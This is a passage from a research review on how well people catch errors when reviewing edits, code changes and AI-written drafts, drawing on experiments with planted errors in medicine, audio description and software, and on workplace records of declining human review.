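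Participants spent about 16% of their viewing time on the edited area when it was small and 60% when it was large. Whether the new object made sense had no detectable effect on how much they looked at it, but it changed their odds of correctly calling the picture edited by a factor of about two. They looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited picture. Deng's analysis of response times, which kept only correct answers, covers 841 of those 1,704 trials. This implies that participants caught about half of the edits, even though they knew what they were looking for and more than half of all the recorded trials contained an edit.

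The finding about size is less interesting than it sounds, because a region that fills a third of a picture will get about a third of the glances even from someone looking at random. Relative to their area, the small edits attracted more attention than the large ones. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, and 59 people is a small sample. The effect of plausibility is better supported, since it survived a correction for the number of statistical tests. It is also relevant to tracked changes, which can show exactly where a dose has changed but leave the reader to notice that the new dose is wrong. That is probably harder when the error is plausible, like "50 mg" or the cat in this experiment, than when it is implausible, like "50 kg" or the toaster.

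Diff readers have one advantage over Deng's participants, who saw only the altered picture, because a diff also shows the original wording. This should help most with unrequested changes, where the original wording is usually right.

### Where the change is in the diff

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file listed in more than half of reviews.

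Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects how often reviewers find a defect in it. They wrote a code change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped these two files for about half of the 106 participants, most of whom were software developers. They told nobody about the defects and asked everyone to review the code as they normally would.

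One defect was in a function that calculated discounts. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other defect was a missing instruction that caused the program to charge British customers twice for shipping. Here, 26 of 50 people (52%) found the defect when its file came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

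Researchers often quote the result for the discount defect as 64%, which is easy to misread because it is the fall in the odds of finding the defect, not in the catch rate. The odds were 34 to 22 when the defect came first and 18 to 32 when it came last. The catch rate fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or about two-fifths.

Because the study used only one example of each defect, it isn't clear why position mattered more for the discount. Participants did have the first file on screen longer than the last, at 8.6 minutes on average against 6.1. Afterwards, 73% said the discount defect's position had made no difference to whether they found it. A reviewer may therefore be wrong to feel equally confident about the first page and the last, and asking the reviewer won't reveal the mistake.

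Real code reviews show the same decline in activity. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that later files received fewer comments. This held even after they allowed for the number of lines changed and for test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and get less attention anyway.

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it did so as part of a fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files listed first had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth, a very small effect for such a long list.

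The measure is crude, though, because Rahman and colleagues identified fixes by searching developers' notes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "error". A later fix may concern a fault introduced after the earlier review, and a rate of over 50% suggests that the method labels much routine maintenance as bugs. This noise would tend to hide a real effect of position. The controlled experiment is better evidence that order can matter, but the records are a reason to doubt that the effect is as large as 25 points in ordinary work.

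### How much there is to read

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, nearly all professional developers, to review three code changes. Each change contained several errors, most of them planted. All three changes came from the same text editor, which none of the participants had worked on.

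| | Small change | Change B | Change A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 | 490 |
| Errors present | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Average share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 min | 26.9 min | 23.9 min |
| Time per line | 16 sec | 7 sec | 3 sec |

The errors varied in difficulty, so their catch rates can't be compared directly. To get around this, Baum and colleagues put the same type of mistake in both the small change and change A. In this mistake, one piece of code takes two values in a fixed order, such as a column's old and new positions, and another piece supplies them in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 people (76%) caught it. Of the 25 people whose first long review was change A, 9 (36%) caught one of its two examples.

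An error like this is hard to spot because neither piece of code looks wrong by itself. The reader has to hold one in mind while reading the other. Baum and colleagues measured this ability, known as working memory, by having participants remember letters while they did sums. Participants with higher scores found somewhat more of the errors that involved two places (a rank correlation of 0.24), but no more of the errors visible in one place. In a report, a two-place error would be a total that no longer matches its table, or the dosing row that still gives 15 mg after the text has changed to 50 mg.

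The time people spent reviewing predicted how many errors they found better than working memory did. Across the three reviews, each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more error found. People spent far less time on each line when there were more lines, as the table shows. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the longer changes overloaded their reviewers or whether the reviewers decided to put in less effort, and the two problems would need different remedies.

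Everyone did the small review first, so tiredness might account for part of the drop. People showed some sign of tiring, spending 30 minutes on their first long review and 21 on their second, and finding fewer errors in the second. But they caught the swapped values about equally often in both. When the same example appeared in the first long review, 9 of 25 people found it, and when it appeared in the second, 10 of 25 did. Size seems to have mattered more than fatigue for that error. The people who finished may also have been unusually persistent, because 92 people submitted the small review and only 50 completed all three.

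The experiment also tested whether putting related pieces of a change next to each other helps reviewers. They found a median of 10.1 errors an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but results varied so much between reviewers that the difference could be due to chance.

### The 400-line rule

Many programmers know the rule that a reviewer should read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a 2006 study at Cisco. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines. They found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, advertises a white paper in which the figure is "almost zero after 400".

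The number of defects found per 1,000 lines doesn't show what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many defects Cisco's code contained. Long changes may have fewer defects per line, for instance because they include a lot of relocated code. Very short changes also produce extreme values. One defect counts as 50 per 1,000 lines in a 20-line change, but as two in a 500-line change.

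The defect counts come from only 300 of the study's 2,500 reviews. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a mikeconley.ca blog post that works through the original chapter, the researchers didn't fully trust the defect records in the software, so they counted defects from the discussions in those 300 reviews instead. In 61% of them, the reviewers had found no defects. A "defect" was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, which could include matters of taste.

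The same post reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. This could explain why they found fewer defects per line in larger changes, even if there were no limit on how many lines a person can take in. For example, a reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour and always stops after an hour would find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 in a 1,000-line change. However, *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) interprets the same Cisco data as showing that the hourly rate falls above 300 lines.

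The planted errors in Baum and colleagues' experiment are a better test, though a small one. People caught a smaller share of the errors at 233 lines than at 31, but the share was no lower at 490. A 400-line limit would have allowed the 233-line review, in which people missed about two-thirds of the errors. Rahman and colleagues found no simple rule in their records either. The rate of later fixes was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both smaller and larger ones. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%.

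Shorter reviews are probably better, but the evidence for a safe number of lines is weak. It is even weaker for prose, because none of these researchers measured reviews of prose.

Another result from Cisco is relevant to AI editors that summarise their own changes. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. According to AgileConnection's article, writing the notes may have led authors to catch their own mistakes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The researchers read 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. mikeconley.ca favours the second. If the benefit came from authors rereading their own work, an AI model's summary would provide the same benefit only if the model rechecked its edit while writing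 the summary.

### Experts with time to reread

Many of these tasks put people at a disadvantage that a professional reader wouldn't have. Reviewers of scientific papers are experts in the subject, can take days over a manuscript, and can reread it as often as they like. Two experiments at the *British Medical Journal* measured how many planted errors these reviewers catch.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two of the weaknesses. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports made any real difference.

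In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them between papers helped only slightly. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

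The experts' catch rate of around 30% is low, but it includes only the errors they wrote down, and they may have noticed more. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. Journal reviewers are also usually unpaid and aren't held responsible if the paper turns out to be wrong, so a pharmacist signing off a leaflet might read more carefully.

The errors also differed from a changed digit. Many were flaws in method, which a reviewer can find only by thinking about what the study should have done. The reviewers had no diff, so they had to judge an entire paper instead of a few marked changes. Their results are therefore a closer guide to what happens when an AI model returns a complete new draft and the person responsible reads it in full without the old one to compare.

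## Experiments with planted errors in AI-written drafts

Most experiments on how well people check AI text use drafts that a model wrote from scratch, such as a reply to a patient, rather than edits to the reader's own text. Readers have no earlier version or diff, so they have to check the draft against its source or their own knowledge. In some experiments researchers planted the errors, and in others they found them in the drafts afterwards. Unlike users of the editor InkSync, none of the readers had software to point out doubtful passages.

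Without an earlier version to compare against, reviewers probably catch fewer errors such as a changed dose, where a diff would show the original figure. A diff helps much less with a paragraph of advice that the model has added to a leaflet, because there is no old wording to compare it with. The results therefore apply most directly to newly written passages and to full rewrites read without the original. They probably underestimate how many errors people catch in small tracked changes to a familiar text.

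### Doctors checking replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, which the doctor edits and sends. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this process with 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington. MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes the work as a way to understand the risks before MedStar's own doctors use such tools.

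Each doctor reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four planted errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without any edits. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, then at least four edited the draft but left the error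 in, and a clinic that assumed every edited draft had been corrected would be wrong about those four.

The seriousness of the error made little difference. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with each error, so five to seven caught it. Five caught the child's ketoacidosis. At most seven (35%) corrected the misspelt medicine name, well below the 70% to 90% that Panko estimates for proofreaders. Some doctors may have noticed the misspelling and thought it too trivial to fix, but none would knowingly have told a parent that a diabetic emergency was a stomach bug.

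Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. A plausible answer may also have kept them from thinking of a different one. Vomiting fits both a stomach bug and ketoacidosis, so a doctor who has just read a sensible reply about stomach bugs may not consider diabetes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which would call for different remedies. If the first is right, doctors would become even less watchful as errors became rarer, whereas a plausible answer could mislead them even in the first draft of the day.

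Afterwards, 18 of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the 20 had sent at least one flawed reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who believed the drafts were safe.

The doctors were poorly calibrated, although the evidence is indirect. They rated the drafts rather than their own checking, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no known error. A more direct test would ask each doctor how many errors they thought they had missed. Still, with errors in two of every nine drafts, the replies would be safe only if doctors caught nearly all the errors, and these doctors caught about a third.

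### A comparison with human drafts

Biro and colleagues didn't have a group of doctors check replies written by another person, so their result doesn't show that AI drafts are harder to check than human ones. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) did include human drafts in a trial at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Their paper, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened to the patient in hospital.

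The study compared two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays lasting four to eight days. Doctors had written one at the time, and a tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the other. Ten residents (doctors in training) then improved both versions without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each version. Eight senior doctors compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

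| Which edited version had fewer false or invented statements? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The doctors' version | 52 (26%) |
| The AI version | 19 (9.5%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the doctors' version, the difference was slight. The senior doctors found the AI versions more complete and rated the two about equally overall.

After three minutes of editing by a resident doctor, the AI versions were rated somewhat less accurate than the human ones. These ratings don't give a catch rate, because the senior doctors saw only the edited versions. The AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with, or the residents may have caught a smaller share of them. The residents changed less of the AI text (31.5%, against 44.8% of the doctors' text), but that could be because it needed less work.

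The average AI draft was 282 words. Three minutes is enough to read that and make some changes, but not to look up every statement in several days of hospital notes. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the residents didn't know the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to detect. The doctor who treated the patient would be more likely to remember, for example, that a fever came before the operation.

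The models could read only a limited amount of text, so the tool summarised the notes and then summarised its own summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models can read much longer records without this workaround, so the number of errors in these drafts is out of date, but it is still hard to check a smooth account against a long record.

### Checking a familiar case

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past patients without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same patients in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

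An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

That is a catch rate of 83%, but it comes from a single error. With only six doctors, the true rate even for that error could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. An invented splint is also easier to catch than many errors, because a doctor who remembers the case knows the patient didn't have one. In this respect, the Seoul doctors were more like authors reviewing an edit of their own text than Biro's doctors were. But the invention appeared in only one in 50 drafts, which should have made it easier to miss.

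The audit also found six omissions but didn't measure how often the doctors repaired them. Song and colleagues instead checked whether the same doctors had mentioned the missing items when writing without AI. In 21 of 36 notes they hadn't, and Song and colleagues conclude that the items were probably unimportant. In the other 15, the doctor had mentioned the item an hour or more earlier, so checking whether the doctor put it back into the AI draft would have shown whether drafts make people forget things.

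Three other doctors rated all the notes without knowing their origin. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the unedited AI drafts 4.45 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the notes written without AI 4.20. The lower score for the edited drafts is weak evidence that editing made them less correct, because each rater saw the same AI draft six times and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing of each case, the edited and unedited drafts no longer differed significantly in correctness. Editing removed invented information from five notes but did not make the notes as a whole measurably more accurate.

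### Small inaccuracies and missing steps

Reviewers should need to rely less on memory when the source is on the screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied audio description, in which a narrator tells blind viewers what a video shows. They recruited 30 people who had never done this work and gave them videos about two minutes long. The participants wrote descriptions from scratch for some videos and edited GPT-4o drafts for others. The weaker drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and the better ones came from a longer prompt with professional guidelines.

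Participants could replay the video as often as they liked, yet most left small errors in place. In a lesson on paper folding, the better draft described a 45-degree turn of the paper as the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 people corrected it. In a biology lesson, the draft described a circle around the "center" of a nerve cell, but the circle surrounded only the middle of one section. Two of 15 people revised that sentence, and one of them just deleted the word "center". People did correct a draft that described a horizontal fold as diagonal, an error that is easier to see.

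These catch rates are probably lower than the average for small errors, because Do and colleagues picked the errors afterwards to illustrate what people had overlooked, rather than planting them.

The evidence on omissions is stronger because it includes people who worked without a draft. A cooking video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both drafts left it out. Of the 16 people who wrote their own description, 14 (88%) included the instruction. Of the 14 who edited a draft, six (43%) added it: five of the eight with the better draft and one of the six with the weaker one. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 people.

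Working from a draft seems to have made people overlook an instruction that most of them would otherwise have noticed. A diff couldn't have helped, since the baking powder was never in the text. The same could happen when someone asks an AI model to add a section to a report, then checks what the section says without thinking about what it left out.

The gap between the two drafts is less certain because the samples are small (one of six against five of eight). Do and colleagues point out that the weaker drafts needed far more correction, averaging 11.3 deletions per session against 1.1 for the better ones. People busy fixing obvious faults may have less attention left to notice a missing ingredient. If so, an AI editor that makes many trivial changes would also make its omissions harder to find.

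The wording of a draft can persist even when someone improves the content. When editing a draft about a clip from the film *Tangled*, one participant added a missing action by Rapunzel but kept the draft's "the woman" instead of naming her. Editing also introduced new errors. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce that nobody named. The model had taken "chili sauce" from the video's YouTube description, which the participants couldn't see. A reviewer who doesn't have the model's sources may replace a correct detail with a guess.

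### Polished text and lighter editing

AI text is usually fluent, and readers may take good prose as a sign of sound content. The software company Atlassian tested this with 903 office workers, who reviewed a proposal to reduce requests for IT support. The proposal had two planted flaws. It described a self-help website without a plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of a fall in requests. One group read a rough version, and another read a version that AI had polished. The polishing makes this experiment closer to AI editing than the others, although the reviewers hadn't written the original.

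People who read the polished version were 22% less likely to mention the missing plan and 15% less likely to mention the wrong measure than people who read the rough version. Atlassian gives only these relative figures, so the absolute effect could be large or small. A 22% drop could take the share of readers who mentioned a flaw from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%.

People spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so skimming doesn't seem to be the explanation. Together, the two figures suggest that the polished version was also longer, so readers may have had to work through more text to reach the same two flaws.

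The experiment counted only the flaws that people mentioned, so some readers may have noticed a flaw and kept quiet. Readers of the polished version were also 18% less willing to give criticism. A third group read the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback, which almost entirely removed the effect. A label can't make a proposal any clearer, so this fits the idea that people had treated the polished text as finished. Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about as often with or without the polish.

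Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found that people also edit AI text more lightly than human text when they don't know where it came from. They paid 297 people, most of them students and all with a background in computing, to revise abstracts of published papers for an imaginary conference, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Participants changed an average of 245 characters in abstracts by GPT-4o and 310 in the papers' original abstracts. Participants also found the AI abstracts slightly more readable. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the originals.

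Telling people that an abstract came from AI didn't make them edit it more. The average amount of editing fell to 210 characters, though this drop could be due to chance. Naming the source may prompt less editing than telling people the work is unfinished and asking for criticism.

People who edit a draft less may still check it just as well. Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI abstracts may have needed fewer changes. When participants didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the revised AI abstracts and 73% of the revised human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study shows how much people tend to change, which is only loosely related to how many errors they would catch.

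### Which errors people catch

The experiments that tracked particular errors give very different catch rates.

| Error in the draft | Kind of error | Readers | Corrected or revised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splint and dressing that nobody applied | Invention | Emergency doctors | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Turn of 45 degrees instead of 90 | Small inaccuracy | Novice describers | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Circle around the wrong part of a nerve cell | Small inaccuracy | Novice describers | 2 of 15 (13%) |
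| No warning of a child's diabetic emergency | Omission | Primary care doctors | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| No baking powder, better draft | Omission | Novice describers | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| No baking powder, weaker draft | Omission | Novice describers | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The results make more sense when we consider how readers could have found each error. Emergency doctors could spot the splint error because it contradicted what they remembered. The angle contradicted only the video, so a reader had to doubt a reasonable number and go back to check it. The readers and tasks differ too much to rank the types of error, since a novice might well have missed the splint and a geometry teacher might have corrected the angle.

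Readers can find an omission only by working out for themselves what the text should contain, because there is nothing on the page to doubt. This was fairly easy for the baking powder, which the video displayed in writing. It was harder for the child's ketoacidosis, which readers had to diagnose themselves when the draft already offered a different diagnosis.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville found that the strongest models do most of their damage by corrupting text that stays in place. If that continues, small inaccuracies will be the errors that matter most for AI editing. With tracked changes, the reader would also see the original 90 degrees, so the catch rate for such an edit is probably well above one in 13, but these experiments don't show how far above.

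### How far to trust the catch rates

With so few participants, chance could have moved these rates a lot in either direction. Five of 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis, which is compatible with a true rate between 9% and 49%. The small number of planted errors is a bigger problem. Biro and colleagues' average comes from only four errors, and four others might have given a very different result. Small studies may also get more attention when their results are alarming, which would make the best-known catch rates too low.

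In Biro and colleagues' experiment, an unusually high 22% of drafts contained errors. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. Because people miss more errors when errors are rare, the experiment probably overstates the share of errors a doctor would catch in an ordinary week. The overstatement may be modest, though, because the doctors missed most of the errors, and one who noticed a single bad draft out of 18 would have thought errors were rare anyway.

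The absence of real patients, by contrast, may have lowered the catch rate considerably. Doctors might read more carefully when a mistake could injure someone they know, and they would know things about the patient that no simulation supplies. The Seoul doctors' success with the splint is weak evidence that familiarity helps. However, a volunteer who knows that researchers will examine the replies may take more care than a doctor clearing an inbox after a full day of appointments. Careful checking also uses up the time that the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

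The scoring may understate the catch rate. epocrates describes the errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts as "insufficiently addressed", which suggests that a partial correction counted as a miss. For example, a doctor who added "call us if he gets worse" to the reply about the child would have reduced the danger without correcting the diagnosis.

The missing comparison with human drafts doesn't change the catch rate, but it affects what a clinic should conclude from it. If doctors also miss two-thirds of the errors in colleagues' drafts, switching to human drafts would help only if those drafts contained fewer errors. A doctor writing the reply unaided might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The baking powder result is better evidence that a draft can itself cause a miss, because that study included people who did the same task without a draft.

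None of these experiments followed readers over months of use. Subramanian and Rosner call for studies that do, partly to find out whether doctors start to copy the errors and biases of the tools they are supposed to check.

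## Records and surveys of review at work

Records of ordinary work can cover the same reviewers for months or years, which none of the experiments with AI drafts did. These records can show whether reviewers put less effort into each change over time and whether obvious problems followed, but not what share of errors the reviewers caught.

The fullest records come from programming, because developers review code in software that logs each step. A developer submits proposed changes as a pull request. A colleague reads the diff, perhaps comments on it, and approves it or asks for changes. The new code is then merged into the program.

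### A company that tripled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, up from almost none.

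The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

Because the total had tripled, those percentages don't show how much reviewing people did. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests a month and ends with 310.

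| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. In the logs for individuals, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have slackened, but most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

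Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from 44% to 31%, even though the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer can still read carefully and approve without commenting if they find nothing wrong. AI reviewers may also explain some of the drop by raising points that a person would once have raised, since the share of pull requests with an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%.

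He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with other code by the same author in the same month, allowing for the size of the change. The AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the other code. After the target came in, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Human review decreased for both groups as volume grew and the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

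Overall speed figures would have hidden the delays in pull requests with a commented review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from the first piece of work to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were bypassing detailed human review.

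### What did not get worse

Reverts, which are pull requests that cancel an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of the total at the end of the records than at the beginning. That share should have risen if thinner review had let through many more serious faults. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times.

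The researchers also checked whether AI-written code needed quick repairs. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

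These results matter as much as the fall in human review. The share of pull requests with a human comment almost halved while AI was writing most of the code, and no visible surge in failures followed. Tests and AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer caught. Much of the earlier human review may also have caught very little, as seems to have been the case at Cisco.

Subtle errors could still have increased without affecting either measure. Before developers revert a change, somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. They would do this within hours if the program crashed, but might not notice for months if it charged one group of customers the wrong price. The count of quick repairs includes only fixes by the same author within one or two weeks, so it misses later fixes and fixes by colleagues. It is also noisy,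 because after 45.5% of merged pull requests the author submitted a fix within a week anyway. People are also less likely to come across a subtle fault by accident when fewer of them read the code.

A less reassuring figure from the same company is that bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. Part of the rise may not be real, since they identified fixes largely from titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

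### AI-written and human-written code in the same projects

A single company can't show whether people elsewhere review AI-written code differently. In May 2026, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests in public projects on GitHub. They found that 61% of the AI-written ones had received no review from either a person or a machine. That figure is easy to misread, because it includes many projects with no human-written pull requests in the comparison. In the projects that had both kinds, the pattern was different:

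| Who reviewed the pull request | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing nearly the same share of AI-written and human-written pull requests (30.1% and 30.8%). About 26% of human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Excluding these and commands to other automatic tools, people wrote 43 comments per 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

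That gap probably overstates the difference in scrutiny. Someone who tells an agent to handle a missing value has usually read the code and found the problem. The remaining comments also include many like "thanks" and "looks good to me". The comparison suggests only that people discuss AI-written code less but are about as likely to look at it.

Studies disagree about how review changes over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed AI-written code at least ten times during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

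In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think people got used to approving AI code and checked it less carefully. However, they had no measure of the code's quality, and the AI agents received updates during those months, so the code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Even if it did improve, there is some cause for concern, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

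Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if people are reviewing a larger share of AI-written pull requests but checking each one less thoroughly.

Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI for it. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if these checks count as independent, but less if they count as developers checking their own work.

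### From code to prose

The person who asks an AI model to edit a contract usually reviews the edit too. In these records, the closest match to ordinary document editing is therefore a developer checking code from their own AI agent. In programming, a colleague normally reviews the code, which is more protection than a document typically gets.

Volume should affect the review of prose too. The software company's reviewers could comment on only so many pull requests a month, and lawyers and editors also have limited reading time. If AI triples the number of edits and the number of readers rises by half, the readers will have to skim or skip more of the edits.

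The steady rate of reverts is much less likely to carry over to documents. By the time a person reads a code change, a compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run, has usually rejected anything malformed. Automatic tests may also have run the program and compared its output with the expected results. These checks catch some of the errors a reviewer would miss, and a broken program often fails in ways users notice.

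Most documents have no equivalent of these other safeguards. If an edit deletes the "not" from a leaflet's advice about milk, the file still opens and prints, the spelling checker finds nothing wrong, and the error might go unnoticed until a patient gets sick. A publisher that cut back human review as far as this company did would weaken its main protection, whereas the company still had several others.

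Ordinary offices keep poor records of review because accepting a tracked change removes its mark. Hospitals are a partial exception because some of their software stores both the AI model's draft and the doctor's final version.

### Clinical notes that doctors leave alone

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California produced 7,545 notes this way. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report how much the doctors changed each draft, but the vendor could supply this figure for only 960 notes. The doctors left 143 of the 960 (14.9%) unchanged. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words.

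The doctors also rated 356 drafts from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About a third of the drafts had some fault. In 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%), the doctor thought that a fault could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. These faults included a wrong dose and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. These rates include only the faults that the doctors noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

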